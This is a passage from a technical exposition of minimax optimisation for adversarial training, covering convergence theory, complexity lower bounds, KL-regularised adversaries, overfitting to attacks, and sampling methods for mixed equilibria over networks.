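Those guarantees assume that the loss is convex in the model's parameters and concave in the adversary's. When both players are deep networks, the loss is neither, and a saddle point may not exist. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local solution in which the adversary responds to the model. A pair $(\theta,\omega)$ is a *local minimax point* if $\omega$ is a local maximum of the payoff for this $\theta$ and, for every sufficiently small distance, $\theta$ is a local minimum of the worst-case loss over adversaries within that distance of $\omega$.

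One of their examples has the payoff

$$-\theta^2+5\theta\omega-\omega^2.$$

The point (0, 0) is not a saddle point, because with $\omega$ fixed at 0 the model can lower the payoff by moving in either direction. But if the model moves to $\theta$, the adversary's best response is $\omega=2.5\,\theta$, which raises the payoff to $5.25\,\theta^2$. A model that moves first should therefore stay at 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

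In the limit of small steps, gradient steps converge to this point, (0, 0), if the adversary's step size is larger than the model's, circle it if the two are equal, and diverge if the adversary's is smaller. Jin and colleagues proved more generally that, as the ratio of the adversary's step size to the model's goes to infinity, the stable limit points of training are exactly the local minimax points, except in degenerate cases where the payoff has no curvature in some direction of the adversary's parameters.

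The game with loss $\theta\omega$ is one of these degenerate cases, and there a faster adversary makes the players diverge faster. Separate step sizes help once the KL penalty gives the payoff a curvature of $-\lambda$ in $\omega$. If the model's step size is $a$ and the adversary's is $b$, then while the players spiral, each step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by $1-b\lambda+ab$ on average. This factor is below 1 when $a<\lambda$, so only the model's step size has to be smaller than $\lambda$. With $a=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.2$, raising $b$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the factor from 0.99 to 0.90, and a tenfold reduction in distance takes 44 steps instead of 460.

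However, local minimax points need not exist either, and the best overall solution may not be one. For the payoff $0.2\,\theta\omega-\cos\omega$, with $\omega$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the adversary has two equally good responses at $\theta=0$, namely $\omega=\pi$ and $\omega=-\pi$. The first becomes more damaging if $\theta$ rises, and the second if $\theta$ falls, so the model's best choice is $\theta=0$. But against either response alone, the model's gradient there is about 0.63 in size, so a gradient step moves it away from 0. A KL adversary with a symmetric reference distribution averages the opposing gradients to zero, so the model stays at 0, as in the earlier example with the worst-case loss $|\theta|$.

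### What complexity theory rules out

In ordinary minimisation, each sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss, so training cannot go in circles. A game has no single quantity that both players' steps reduce. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, showed that this makes finding a solution exponentially harder. For smooth payoffs, they sought a pair of choices from which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by moving at most $\delta$. Such a pair always exists when $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\epsilon/L}$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes. For large $\delta$ it may not exist, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

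Their main result is that, for small $\delta$, finding the pair is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class have no polynomial-time algorithm. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on this belief, that an algorithm that can only query the payoff and its gradient needs a number of queries exponential in the dimension $d$, even when the required accuracy and the smoothness are polynomial in $d$. For minimisation, a number of queries proportional to $L/\epsilon$ is enough.

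But this result covers games in which one player's options depend on the other's choice. In adversarial training they usually do not, since an attacker may perturb an image by the same amount whatever the network's parameters are. The proof requires this dependence. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that when the two players face different constraints that depend on each other's choices, the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff, a case that is easy to solve when each player's options are fixed.

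*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed this gap by proving PPAD-hardness when each player freely chooses numbers between 0 and 1. The payoff in the proof encodes a circuit with feedback loops, and each bit is represented by the distance between some of the model's variables and some of the adversary's. At any solution, either every gate works, which solves the circuit, or some gate fails. A failure forces the corresponding variables together, and their values then solve a different PPAD-hard problem.

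*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) also proved an exponential lower bound on gradient queries for the same setting. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved PPAD-hardness even for quadratic payoffs with no squared terms, in which each variable appears in at most three products. Such a payoff can still be non-convex, because it may multiply two of the model's own variables.

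The obstacle is milder when each player has only one parameter. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ queries, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the number of queries by about 3. It is therefore impossible, with queries alone, for the running time to grow only polynomially in the number of digits, and this is unlikely even with full access to the formula for the payoff.

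These worst-case results rule out a gradient method that is guaranteed to work efficiently on every smooth game, but the games in the proofs are artificial, and a particular training run may be much easier. The results also concern points where both players have stopped improving, and the example with two equally good responses shows that the most robust model need not be at such a point.

### What a KL penalty repairs

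Bernasconi and colleagues also point out that the exponential bound does not apply when the payoff is concave in the adversary's choice and each player's options are independent of the other's choice. A suitable local solution then takes only a polynomial number of gradient queries, even when the loss is not convex in $\theta$. The KL-regularised game meets these conditions when the adversary can choose any distribution, because its payoff is strictly concave in $q$. Training can then reach a stationary point of the log-sum-exp loss, but not necessarily its minimum, since the penalty does not make the loss of a deep network convex in $\theta$.

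The concavity is in the probabilities, though, and not in the parameters of a network that produces them. Suppose the adversary divides its probability between two cases, with a fair coin as the reference distribution, and a network outputs a score $\psi$ that gives the first case a probability of $q=1/(1+e^{-\psi})$. If the loss in the first case is higher by $\Delta$, the adversary's gradient is

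$$q(1-q)\,(\Delta-\lambda\psi).$$

The payoff still has a single peak, at $\psi=\Delta/\lambda$. But with $\Delta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the gradient at $\psi=-10$ is only 0.00009, even though the adversary puts almost no probability on the worse case. An adversary network that has stopped targeting a weakness can therefore take a very long time to return to it after the model becomes vulnerable there again.

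With other adversary networks, the payoff has several local maxima. If the adversary is limited to a single narrow bell curve, as in the earlier example with two clusters, there is one near each cluster. Training many adversaries at once, or adding noise to their gradient steps so that they sample from the tilted distribution, can reduce this problem.

### Wide networks that provably converge

Some games between networks do have a convergence guarantee. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) studies payoffs with hidden convexity, meaning that they are non-convex in the networks' parameters but strongly convex in the model's outputs and strongly concave in the adversary's. For these payoffs, alternating gradient steps converge to an equilibrium exponentially fast, with high probability, if both players are sufficiently wide two-layer networks with suitably scaled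 Gaussian initial weights.

The proof tracks the Jacobian of each network, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its parameters. If the smallest singular value of this matrix stays above zero, the network can move its outputs in every direction, so gradient steps on the parameters can act like steps in the easy game between the outputs. A wide random network has this property at the start. The remaining difficulty is showing that training preserves it, which Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis do by bounding the total distance that both networks' parameters move.

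The model has to use a much smaller step size than the adversary. The step sizes in the theorem are $\mu^2/(18L^3)$ for the model and $1/L$ for the adversary, where $L$ is again the smoothness and $\mu$ measures how quickly the adversary's gradient grows as its payoff falls below the maximum. With $L=10$ and $\mu=1$, the model's step size is 1,800 times smaller than the adversary's.

The theorem requires a network far wider than those used in practice. The width grows like $n^3/d$ for $n$ training examples with $d$ input numbers each, whereas comparable results for ordinary training need a width proportional to $n$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers, this is about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires the term that links the players to be bilinear in their outputs, which excludes an adversary that perturbs the images fed into the model. Real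 networks are also much deeper than the ones it covers, so the result shows that convergence is possible in principle but does not explain why adversarial training of image classifiers works as well as it does.

### When the model can treat the attack as fixed

In practice, many methods avoid simultaneous learning. They run the attack for several steps, hold its result constant, and then update the model. Mathematically this is justified by a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Let $\varphi(\theta)=\max_q J(\theta,q)$ be the worst-case loss, where $q$ ranges over a compact set, $J$ is continuous, and its gradient in $\theta$ exists and is continuous in both arguments. The rate at which $\varphi$ changes in a direction $d$ is then

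$$\max_{q^*}\; d\cdot\nabla_\theta J(\theta,q^*),$$

where $q^*$ ranges over *all* the adversary's best responses. If there is only one, $\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta J(\theta,q^*)$, and the model can ignore the dependence of $q^*$ on $\theta$.

With a KL penalty and finitely many cases, the best response is unique, and the theorem gives the same gradient of the log-sum-exp loss as the earlier derivation. Dong and colleagues note that the set of all distributions over continuous perturbations may not be compact, and they add assumptions under which the same procedure is valid. If the adversary is restricted to a family of distributions, the gradient is still correct for the restricted game when the best response within that family is unique.

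Standard adversarial training has no KL penalty, and several perturbations can produce the same worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a nonzero gradient at any one of them still gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample.

A gradient step computed from a single worst-case attack can increase the worst-case loss, even in a model with two parameters. Let the loss be $\theta_1+3\delta\theta_2$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is $\theta_1+3|\theta_2|$. At (0, 0) the loss is 0 for every $\delta$. If the attack returns $\delta=1$, the gradient is (1, 3), and a descent step of size $\eta$ leads to $(-\eta,-3\eta)$, where the worst-case loss is $-\eta+9\eta=8\eta$. The worst-case loss rises however small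 the step is, although lowering only $\theta_1$ would have reduced it. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference distribution, the adversary's distribution over $\delta$ is uniform at (0, 0), so the average gradient is (1, 0) and a descent step lowers only $\theta_1$.

Latorre and colleagues propose a method that computes several worst-case perturbations and combines them into a direction that lowers the loss. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a rescaling of the network's internal signals). PGD remained better for the more common networks with batch normalisation and ReLU activations, and Latorre and colleagues know of no theory that explains this. Exact ties between worst-case perturbations may be too rare in large networks to matter much.

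An attack that stops short of the maximum is a more common problem. Let the loss be $\theta\delta^2$, with $\theta$ positive and $\delta$ again between −1 and 1. An attack that starts at $\delta=0$ stays there because the gradient in $\delta$ is zero. The loss at that point is 0, and so is its gradient in $\theta$, so the model doesn't update. The true worst-case loss is $\theta$, whose gradient in $\theta$ is 1. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that training can stall in this way.

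For a KL adversary, the size of the error has a simple bound. Let $e=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|q^*)$ be the payoff that the adversary loses by playing $q$ instead of $q^*$. If no single case has a gradient longer than $G$, Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence, gives

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta,q)-\nabla\varphi(\theta)\big\|\;\le\;G\sqrt{2e/\lambda}.$$

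With a shortfall of 0.001, the error in the model's gradient is at most 4.5% of $G$ at $\lambda=1$ and 14% at $\lambda=0.1$. A stronger adversary therefore has to solve its problem more accurately to keep the same bound. Small batches add further error through bias, which this bound does not include.

Small errors by the adversary do not accumulate. Jin and colleagues proved that if the adversary always comes within $e$ of its maximum payoff, then after $T$ steps gradient descent on the model brings the average squared gradient of a smoothed worst-case loss below $4Le$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. This holds even for non-convex and non-concave games. It is consistent with the complexity results because it assumes the adversary can solve its maximisation problem, which may itself be intractable.

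### Overfitting to the attack and to the data

If the adversary is too weak, the model can change the shape of its loss so that the attack's few steps fail to find adversarial examples, without becoming robust. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Cevher, as percentages of test images classified correctly. Each cell gives the result for the best checkpoint, then the last one. The adaptive attack adjusts its own step size, and BETA is a method by Robey and colleagues that the next subsection explains.

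| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | Ten-step PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 82.0, 75.4 | 42.6, 1.5 | 41.6, 0.0 |
| PGD, ten steps | 83.7, 83.2 | 46.7, 39.9 | 44.4, 42.6 |
| BETA, ten steps | 85.4, 85.3 | 45.7, 45.4 | 44.3, 44.1 |
| BETA, twenty steps | 82.1, 81.7 | 50.0, 48.7 | 45.3, 45.3 |

At the end of training, the network in the first row still classified 94% of images correctly under the one-step attack used in training, but its accuracy under ten-step PGD had fallen from 43% to 1.5%. This collapse is called catastrophic overfitting. The inner maximisation fails because the one-step attack no longer finds perturbations that fool the network, although ten-step PGD still does.

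The slow decline in the second row is robust overfitting. Early stopping and weight perturbation reduce it. The attack stays strong here, so solving the minimax problem more accurately on the training set would not prevent the decline.

### Does cross-entropy make the zero-sum game wrong?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, attribute robust overfitting to the mismatch described earlier, in which an adversary that maximises cross-entropy can fail to cause an error. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error. The model can safely minimise it because a low bound guarantees a low error, but when the adversary raises the bound, the error doesn't necessarily rise.

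How much this matters depends on the number of classes. If the predicted label is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. If the predicted label is right, its probability exceeds $1/K$ with $K$ classes, so the cross-entropy is below $\log K$. With two classes these ranges do not overlap, so an adversary that maximises cross-entropy finds an error whenever one exists, and the objection does not apply. With ten classes, a correctly classified image can have a loss of up to 2.30, and with a thousand classes up to 6.91. A KL penalty does not help. In the earlier dog example, where the harmless perturbation had the higher cross-entropy, a KL adversary with $\lambda=0.2$ and a uniform reference distribution gives that perturbation 24 times the probability of the harmful one.

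The replacement that Robey and colleagues propose is the margin. For each wrong class $j$, the adversary looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta),$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$ and $y$ is the correct label. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If this difference is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if the true maximum is not positive, no allowed perturbation does. The model still minimises cross-entropy on the result. This is BETA, short for "best targeted attack".

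In the table, BETA with ten steps lost almost no accuracy between the best checkpoint and the last, while PGD training lost seven points under ten-step PGD. This fits the argument. But at their best checkpoints the two methods are nearly equal under the adaptive attack, at 44.3% and 44.4%, so choosing the right checkpoint removes most of BETA's advantage. BETA attacks all nine wrong classes separately, so it needs nine times as many gradient computations. With five steps per class it reached only 41.4%, and it still computed 45 gradients per image, compared with ten for PGD. The last PGD checkpoint did better under the adaptive attack than under plain PGD, although the adaptive attack should be stronger, so differences of two or three points in this table are not reliable.

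Cross-entropy cannot be the only cause of robust overfitting, because weight perturbation also reduces robust overfitting while both players keep the same loss. Robey and colleagues are right that the usual formulation gives no guarantee about errors, but this seems to matter little in practice with ten classes. It might matter more on datasets with many classes.

A drawback of their formulation is that Danskin's theorem no longer applies, because the theorem requires the adversary to maximise the same function that the model minimises. When the adversary maximises the margin and the model minimises cross-entropy, holding the attack constant when computing the model's gradient is only an approximation, even if the attack is exact and unique.

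Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, also give the adversary its own objective, a lower bound on the error that they obtain by reflecting the usual loss about the origin. With two classes and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the correct label's score minus the other's, the reflected loss is $-\log(1+e^{m})$. Both losses are largest at the same perturbation. But for an image that the model classifies confidently, with $m=5$, the slope of the usual loss is 0.007 in size and that of the reflected loss is 0.993, so the attack no longer starts where the loss is nearly flat. For two-layer networks of any width and linearly separable data, Mianjy and Arora prove how many steps adversarial training needs, including the attack.

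## Finding a distribution over whole networks by sampling

Randomising gave the left-right game an equilibrium, and it can do the same for games between neural networks. The model chooses a distribution $\mu$ over its own parameters $\theta$, the adversary chooses a distribution $q$ over the parameters $\omega$ of its network, and each player draws one network at random:

$$\min_\mu\;\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\;\omega\sim q}\big[L(\theta,\omega)\big].$$

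In the lifted game, the expected loss is linear in $\mu$ and in $q$ however irregular $L$ is, so the difficulty is now the size of the space rather than the shape of the payoff. A distribution over networks with millions of weights is far too large to store, so the methods below approximate it with samples.

### Two distributions that tilt each other

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that the lifted game has a mixed equilibrium if $L$ is continuous and both parameter sets are compact. If the weights can grow without limit, there may be no equilibrium. For example, if a classifier labels all its data correctly, scaling up its weights can keep lowering the cross-entropy, so no setting of the weights minimises it.

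KL penalties on both players solve this problem:

$$\min_\mu\;\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,q}[L]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0).$$

The model now has a reference distribution $\mu_0$ of its own. Kim, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetric Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics for Distributional Minimax Problems*, prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium if the reference distributions are Gaussian or similar and the gradients of $L$ are bounded and change smoothly. At the equilibrium, each distribution is a tilt against the other:

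$$\mu^*(\theta)\propto\mu_0(\theta)\,e^{-\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q^*}[L(\theta,\omega)]/\lambda},\qquad q^*(\omega)\propto p_0(\omega)\,e^{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu^*}[L(\theta,\omega)]/\lambda}.$$

The two equations depend on each other, so neither gives a solution directly. A small example is a version of the left-right game in which the loss is 2 if both players go left, 1 if both go right and 0 otherwise, and each player's reference distribution is a fair coin.

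| $\lambda$ | Model goes left | Adversary goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 36% |
| No penalty | 33% | 33% |

The duality gap is a natural measure of error. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response. If $\hat\mu$ is the best response to the current $q$, and $\hat q$ is the best response to the current $\mu$, the gap is $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\hat\mu)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|\hat q)$. This follows from applying the earlier identity for the adversary's shortfall to both players.

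### Entropic mirror descent

Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, extended a classical method for finite games to distributions over networks. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to produce images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Entropic mirror descent reweights each player's networks by how well they do against the opponent's current distribution:

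$$\mu_{t+1}(\theta)\propto\mu_t(\theta)\,e^{-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim q_t}[L(\theta,\omega)]},\qquad q_{t+1}(\omega)\propto q_t(\omega)\,e^{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu_t}[L(\theta,\omega)]}.$$

Each update is a KL-penalised best response with the previous distribution as the reference and a multiplier of $1/\eta$. The tilts accumulate, so if both players start from uniform distributions, each player's distribution after $t$ steps is the tilted distribution against the average of all past opponents, with a multiplier of $1/(\eta t)$. With $\eta=0.01$, the multiplier is 0.1 after 1,000 steps.

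Hsieh and colleagues proved that the average of the first $T$ distributions comes within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the equilibrium value. A version with a trial step, like the extragradient method, reduces this error to order $1/T$ if the players use the exact expected losses. With losses estimated from samples, both versions have an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

These rates leave out a large constant. The bound for mirror descent grows with the square root of the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the starting distribution. If the equilibrium puts all its probability on a few individual networks, this divergence is infinite, and so is the bound. Replacing each of those networks with a narrow distribution over similar ones makes the divergence finite, but it then grows in proportion to the number of weights.

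### Langevin dynamics and a single averaged network

Langevin dynamics draws samples from a tilted distribution without computing it. The sampler takes ordinary gradient steps and adds Gaussian noise to each:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\omega)+\sqrt{2\gamma\lambda}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The gradient moves the network towards low loss, and the noise moves it in random directions. After many small steps, the probability of finding the network at $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-L(\theta,\omega)/\lambda}$. The adversary uses the same rule with a plus sign before the gradient. A Gaussian reference distribution adds a small pull towards zero, which is ordinary weight decay.

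To follow mirror descent faithfully, each player would have to compute its gradient against samples of every past opponent. After 100,000 rounds with one sample each, that adds up to about five billion gradient computations per player, even with a single Langevin step per round. Hsieh and colleagues therefore replace each distribution with one averaged network:

1. Each player holds the opponent's current network fixed.
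2. It takes $K$ noisy gradient steps from its own current network.
3. It keeps a running average of the networks it passes through, with more weight on recent ones.
4. It moves its current network part of the way towards this average.

With this shortcut, a round takes only slightly more compute than $K$ ordinary training steps, but it produces one network per player instead of a mixed strategy, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their play. The convergence proof does not cover the shortcut.

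Trained on photographs of bedrooms, the method of Hsieh and colleagues produced reasonable images after 100,000 steps. The standard optimiser Adam produced images earlier in training but had collapsed to noise by that point. RMSProp, another standard optimiser, produced somewhat blurrier images than the method did. Hsieh and colleagues judged the images by eye because they distrusted the usual numerical scores, so the comparison is evidence that their method is stable but doesn't measure its advantage precisely.

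### A payoff that traps gradient methods

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, applied the shortcut to reinforcement learning under the name MixedNE-LD. They motivate it with a game in which an agent picks $\theta$ to maximise a reward and an adversary picks $\omega$ to minimise it, both between −2 and 2:

$$f(\theta,\omega)=\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega.$$

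The equilibrium is (0, 0), with a reward of 0. Both gradients contain the factor $2\theta\omega-1$, so they also vanish wherever $\theta\omega=0.5$. At each of these points the reward is −0.25, the lowest that the agent can get against that $\omega$. At $\theta=1$ and $\omega=0.5$, for example, switching to $\theta=-2$ would raise the reward to 2, but a gradient method does not move because the slope is zero.

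Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that gradient flow, the limit of both ordinary and extragradient steps as the steps become small, always ends on this curve if it starts with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5. The flow cannot reach the equilibrium at (0, 0) unless it starts there, because it keeps $\theta^2+\omega^2$ constant while the players stay within their bounds. This calculation appears in their proof, but it contradicts their claim that the flow converges to the equilibrium from all other starting points. If $\theta\omega$ starts below 0.5, the flow can still end on the curve when $\theta^2+\omega^2$ is above 1, and the players circle forever when it is below 1. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature, keeps $\theta\omega$ constant and so fails too.

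Noise changes this. From a point on the curve, two noisy steps of size $\eta$ reduce the expected value of $\theta\omega$ by

$$4\eta^3(\theta^2+\omega^2)+56\eta^4.$$

The players therefore drift off the curve towards smaller $\theta\omega$, but very slowly. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\theta=\omega\approx0.71$, the expected product falls by 0.0096 from 0.5. The formula assumes full-strength noise, but the experiment multiplied the noise by 0.01, which reduces the fall to about 0.0000004. This is roughly ten thousand times smaller than the random movement in a single step.

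In the experiment, MixedNE-LD nevertheless left the curve after a few rounds. The likely cause is the inner loop, which the theorem leaves out. With $\omega$ fixed at 0.71, the agent is at a local minimum of the reward it is trying to maximise, so each gradient step multiplies any deviation by 1.1. After the experiment's 50 inner steps, noise of this size has typically grown to a deviation of about 1. Almost any small disturbance would have had the same effect, so the example is better evidence for using a little noise and many inner steps than for sampling from a mixed equilibrium.

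### Robust control of simulated robots

The main experiments used eight control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including walking, hopping and balancing a pole. The agent and the adversary each had a policy network with two layers of 64 units. At each time step the simulator carried out a blend of their actions, 90% from the agent and 10% from the adversary. Each method trained for 500,000 time steps with five random seeds. Kamalaruban and colleagues then removed the adversary and changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground.

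Averaged over the seeds, MixedNE-LD outperformed both ordinary gradient steps and an extragradient version of Adam. It also balanced the pole, which an earlier robust method had failed to do. However, the comparison favoured MixedNE-LD, because for each task Kamalaruban and colleagues chose its exploration settings from 24 combinations and those of the other methods from only six. With a different base algorithm, TD3, their method also beat soft actor-critic, a strong method without an adversary, on every task except Walker.

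A further experiment casts doubt on the game as the source of the robustness. Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary from training and kept one noisy gradient step per update. The resulting agent did as well as or better than agents trained against an adversary with ordinary gradient methods, and its training took no extra computation. Noise in the weights favours policies that still work when the weights change slightly, as methods for flat minima do, and such policies may also still work when the robot is heavier.

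The noise was also too weak to sample from a broad distribution. Its scale started between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-4}$, and it shrank by more than 99% over 100,000 updates. Even at $\lambda=10^{-4}$, a policy with a return just 0.01 higher than another's is $e^{100}$ times as probable. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only a more stable training algorithm, not a better solution concept, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

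### What the convergence theorems assume

Kim and colleagues prove convergence for a method that keeps many networks per player. The networks, called particles, all take Langevin steps. The simplest version, in which each player responds to the opponent's current particles, had no general convergence proof when they wrote in 2023. They therefore use the average gradient over all past opponents, which changes more and more slowly, so that the particles can catch up with their target. If $M$ limits the gradients of the loss, the duality gap of the time-averaged distributions is at most about

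$$\frac{32\,M^2}{\alpha^2\lambda^2\,t}$$

after time $t$, with the best averaging weights. Here $\alpha$ is the log-Sobolev constant, which measures how quickly Langevin dynamics forgets its starting point. Against a fixed opponent, the KL divergence to the target shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}$.

The constant $\alpha$ can be extremely small. If the loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value and the references are standard Gaussians, the general lower bound on $\alpha$ is $e^{-4/\lambda}$. This bound is 0.018 at $\lambda=1$ and $4\times10^{-18}$ at $\lambda=0.1$, so the time the theorem requires grows by a factor of about $10^{33}$ between these two values of $\lambda$.

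The bound is pessimistic, but training does slow down sharply as $\lambda$ shrinks. Suppose two regions of good networks are separated by a ridge where the loss is higher by 1. The time the noise takes to push a network over the ridge is roughly proportional to $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 22,000 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 485 million at $\lambda=0.05$. Training can start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it, as some reinforcement-learning methods do. But the schedule with a guarantee lowers $\lambda$ like $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the training time. The error then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

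The slowdown disappears if there are no ridges. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (Cai, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the loss is strongly convex in $\theta$ and strongly concave in $\omega$, with curvature at least $m$. The simple version then converges like $e^{-2mt}$ for any $\lambda$. But such games already have a pure equilibrium that gradient methods find easily, and the losses of deep networks do not meet the assumption.

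Finite steps and finitely many particles add errors. In the theorem of Cai and colleagues, about $270\,d/e$ particles are enough for a KL error of $e$ when the curvature is the same in every direction, where $d$ is the number of weights per player. For ten million weights and an error of 1, this is 2.7 billion networks. In the method of Kim and colleagues, reaching an error of $e$ takes a number of steps that grows like $e^{-1/\alpha}$, so with $\alpha=0.1$ each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the steps by ten billion. Fewer particles or steps may be enough in practice, but neither theorem explains why training with a handful of networks would work.

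Kim and colleagues tested their two methods on a game with one parameter per player, using 1,000 particles and $\lambda=0.01$. Simple Langevin steps settled much faster, but on a different pair of distributions. When Kim and colleagues matched the three methods' final distributions against one another, both of their methods did better than simple Langevin steps.

### Moving towards the best response

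Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2023), in *Entropic Mean-Field Min-Max Problems via Best Response Flow*, avoid the dependence on $\lambda$ in a different way. Each player continuously replaces a small share of its distribution with its current best response. The sum of the two KL divergences to the best responses then falls exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the speed of replacement. The convergence rate of the Fisher–Rao flow, a related method, shrinks exponentially as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

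In practice, a small $\lambda$ limits the step size. Suppose that in the small game with losses 2 and 1, both players replace a share $\beta$ of their distributions with their best responses at every step. At $\lambda=1$ they converge even with $\beta=1$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the best responses change so abruptly that the players move away from the equilibrium unless $\beta$ is below about 0.044. Halving an already small $\lambda$ cuts this limit to roughly a quarter.

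The other is the best response, a tilted distribution over networks that has to be sampled. The second method of Kim and colleagues samples it with an inner loop of Langevin steps. Their bound on the inner error shrinks like $e^{-\alpha\lambda\tau}$ for a loop of length $\tau$, with the same tiny $\alpha$. The flow is fast only because it leaves out the time this sampling takes.

Wang and Chizat (2023), in *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, drop the entropy term and look for the exact mixed equilibrium. Each player keeps a list of networks with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities multiplicatively and the networks by gradient steps. Plain updates sometimes fail to converge, so Wang and Chizat use a form of look-ahead. They prove exponential convergence if the equilibrium is unique, uses finitely many networks, and any small change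 to one of those networks leaves its player worse off.

The players must also start close to the equilibrium. Wang and Chizat show that a player can always find such a starting point by sampling enough networks, keeping them fixed and adjusting only their probabilities. But in a space with millions of dimensions, random samples rarely land near any particular network, so this method mainly helps in small games.

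### Classifiers that choose at random

For image classifiers, the defender can keep a few networks and draw one for each image. Meunier and colleagues first solve the case where the networks are fixed and only their probabilities $w_1,\dots,w_K$ can change. With a KL-penalised attacker and a uniform reference $u$ over the allowed perturbations, the defender minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim u}\Big[e^{\sum_k w_k L(\theta_k,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)/\lambda}\Big].$$

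This is convex in the probabilities, so gradient methods find the best mixture, but the average over perturbations is hard to estimate. For losses between 0 and 1, the error bound with $m$ random perturbations per image is proportional to $e^{1/\lambda}\sqrt{\log K/m}$. At $\lambda=0.1$ with ten classifiers, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about $10^{11}$ perturbations per image, ignoring constants.

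Meunier and colleagues tested mixtures of ten linear classifiers on two classes of points in a plane, with the class centres 3 apart. The best mixture beat the best single classifier only when the attacker could move points by more than 2. They also show that if the classes are far enough apart, some fixed classifier is optimal.

To train the networks themselves on CIFAR-10, they attack the whole mixture, update one randomly chosen network on the resulting images, and occasionally adjust the probabilities. They gained little more than one percentage point, taking the better of two runs for each setting. The gain may be small partly because attacks transfer easily between networks. If the same perturbation fools every network in the mixture, drawing one at random offers no protection.

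Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* that this training procedure is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Their method, FRAT, updates all the networks and their probabilities in every round, moving probability towards networks with a lower loss under attack. The attacker draws perturbations from the tilted distribution by projected Langevin steps, which are PGD steps with added noise. It responds to the average of the defender's past mixtures so that it does not react to every change. Xie and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version with a suitable multiplier approaches an equilibrium of the game *without* the KL penalty at a rate of $1/T$. The proof covers a full distribution over networks, not the small mixture that the algorithm keeps. They report that FRAT is efficient on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

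The protection a random defender gives also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The theory uses the average error over one draw, but an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly, with a fresh draw each time. If an attack fools half of the mixture, ten submissions give it a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. Random choice therefore suits a system where each error does separate harm, such as a spam filter, better than one where the attacker needs only a single success.

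### The cost of keeping many networks

Storing a whole equilibrium is unnecessary. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the adversary has $A$ possible attacks. If the defender draws

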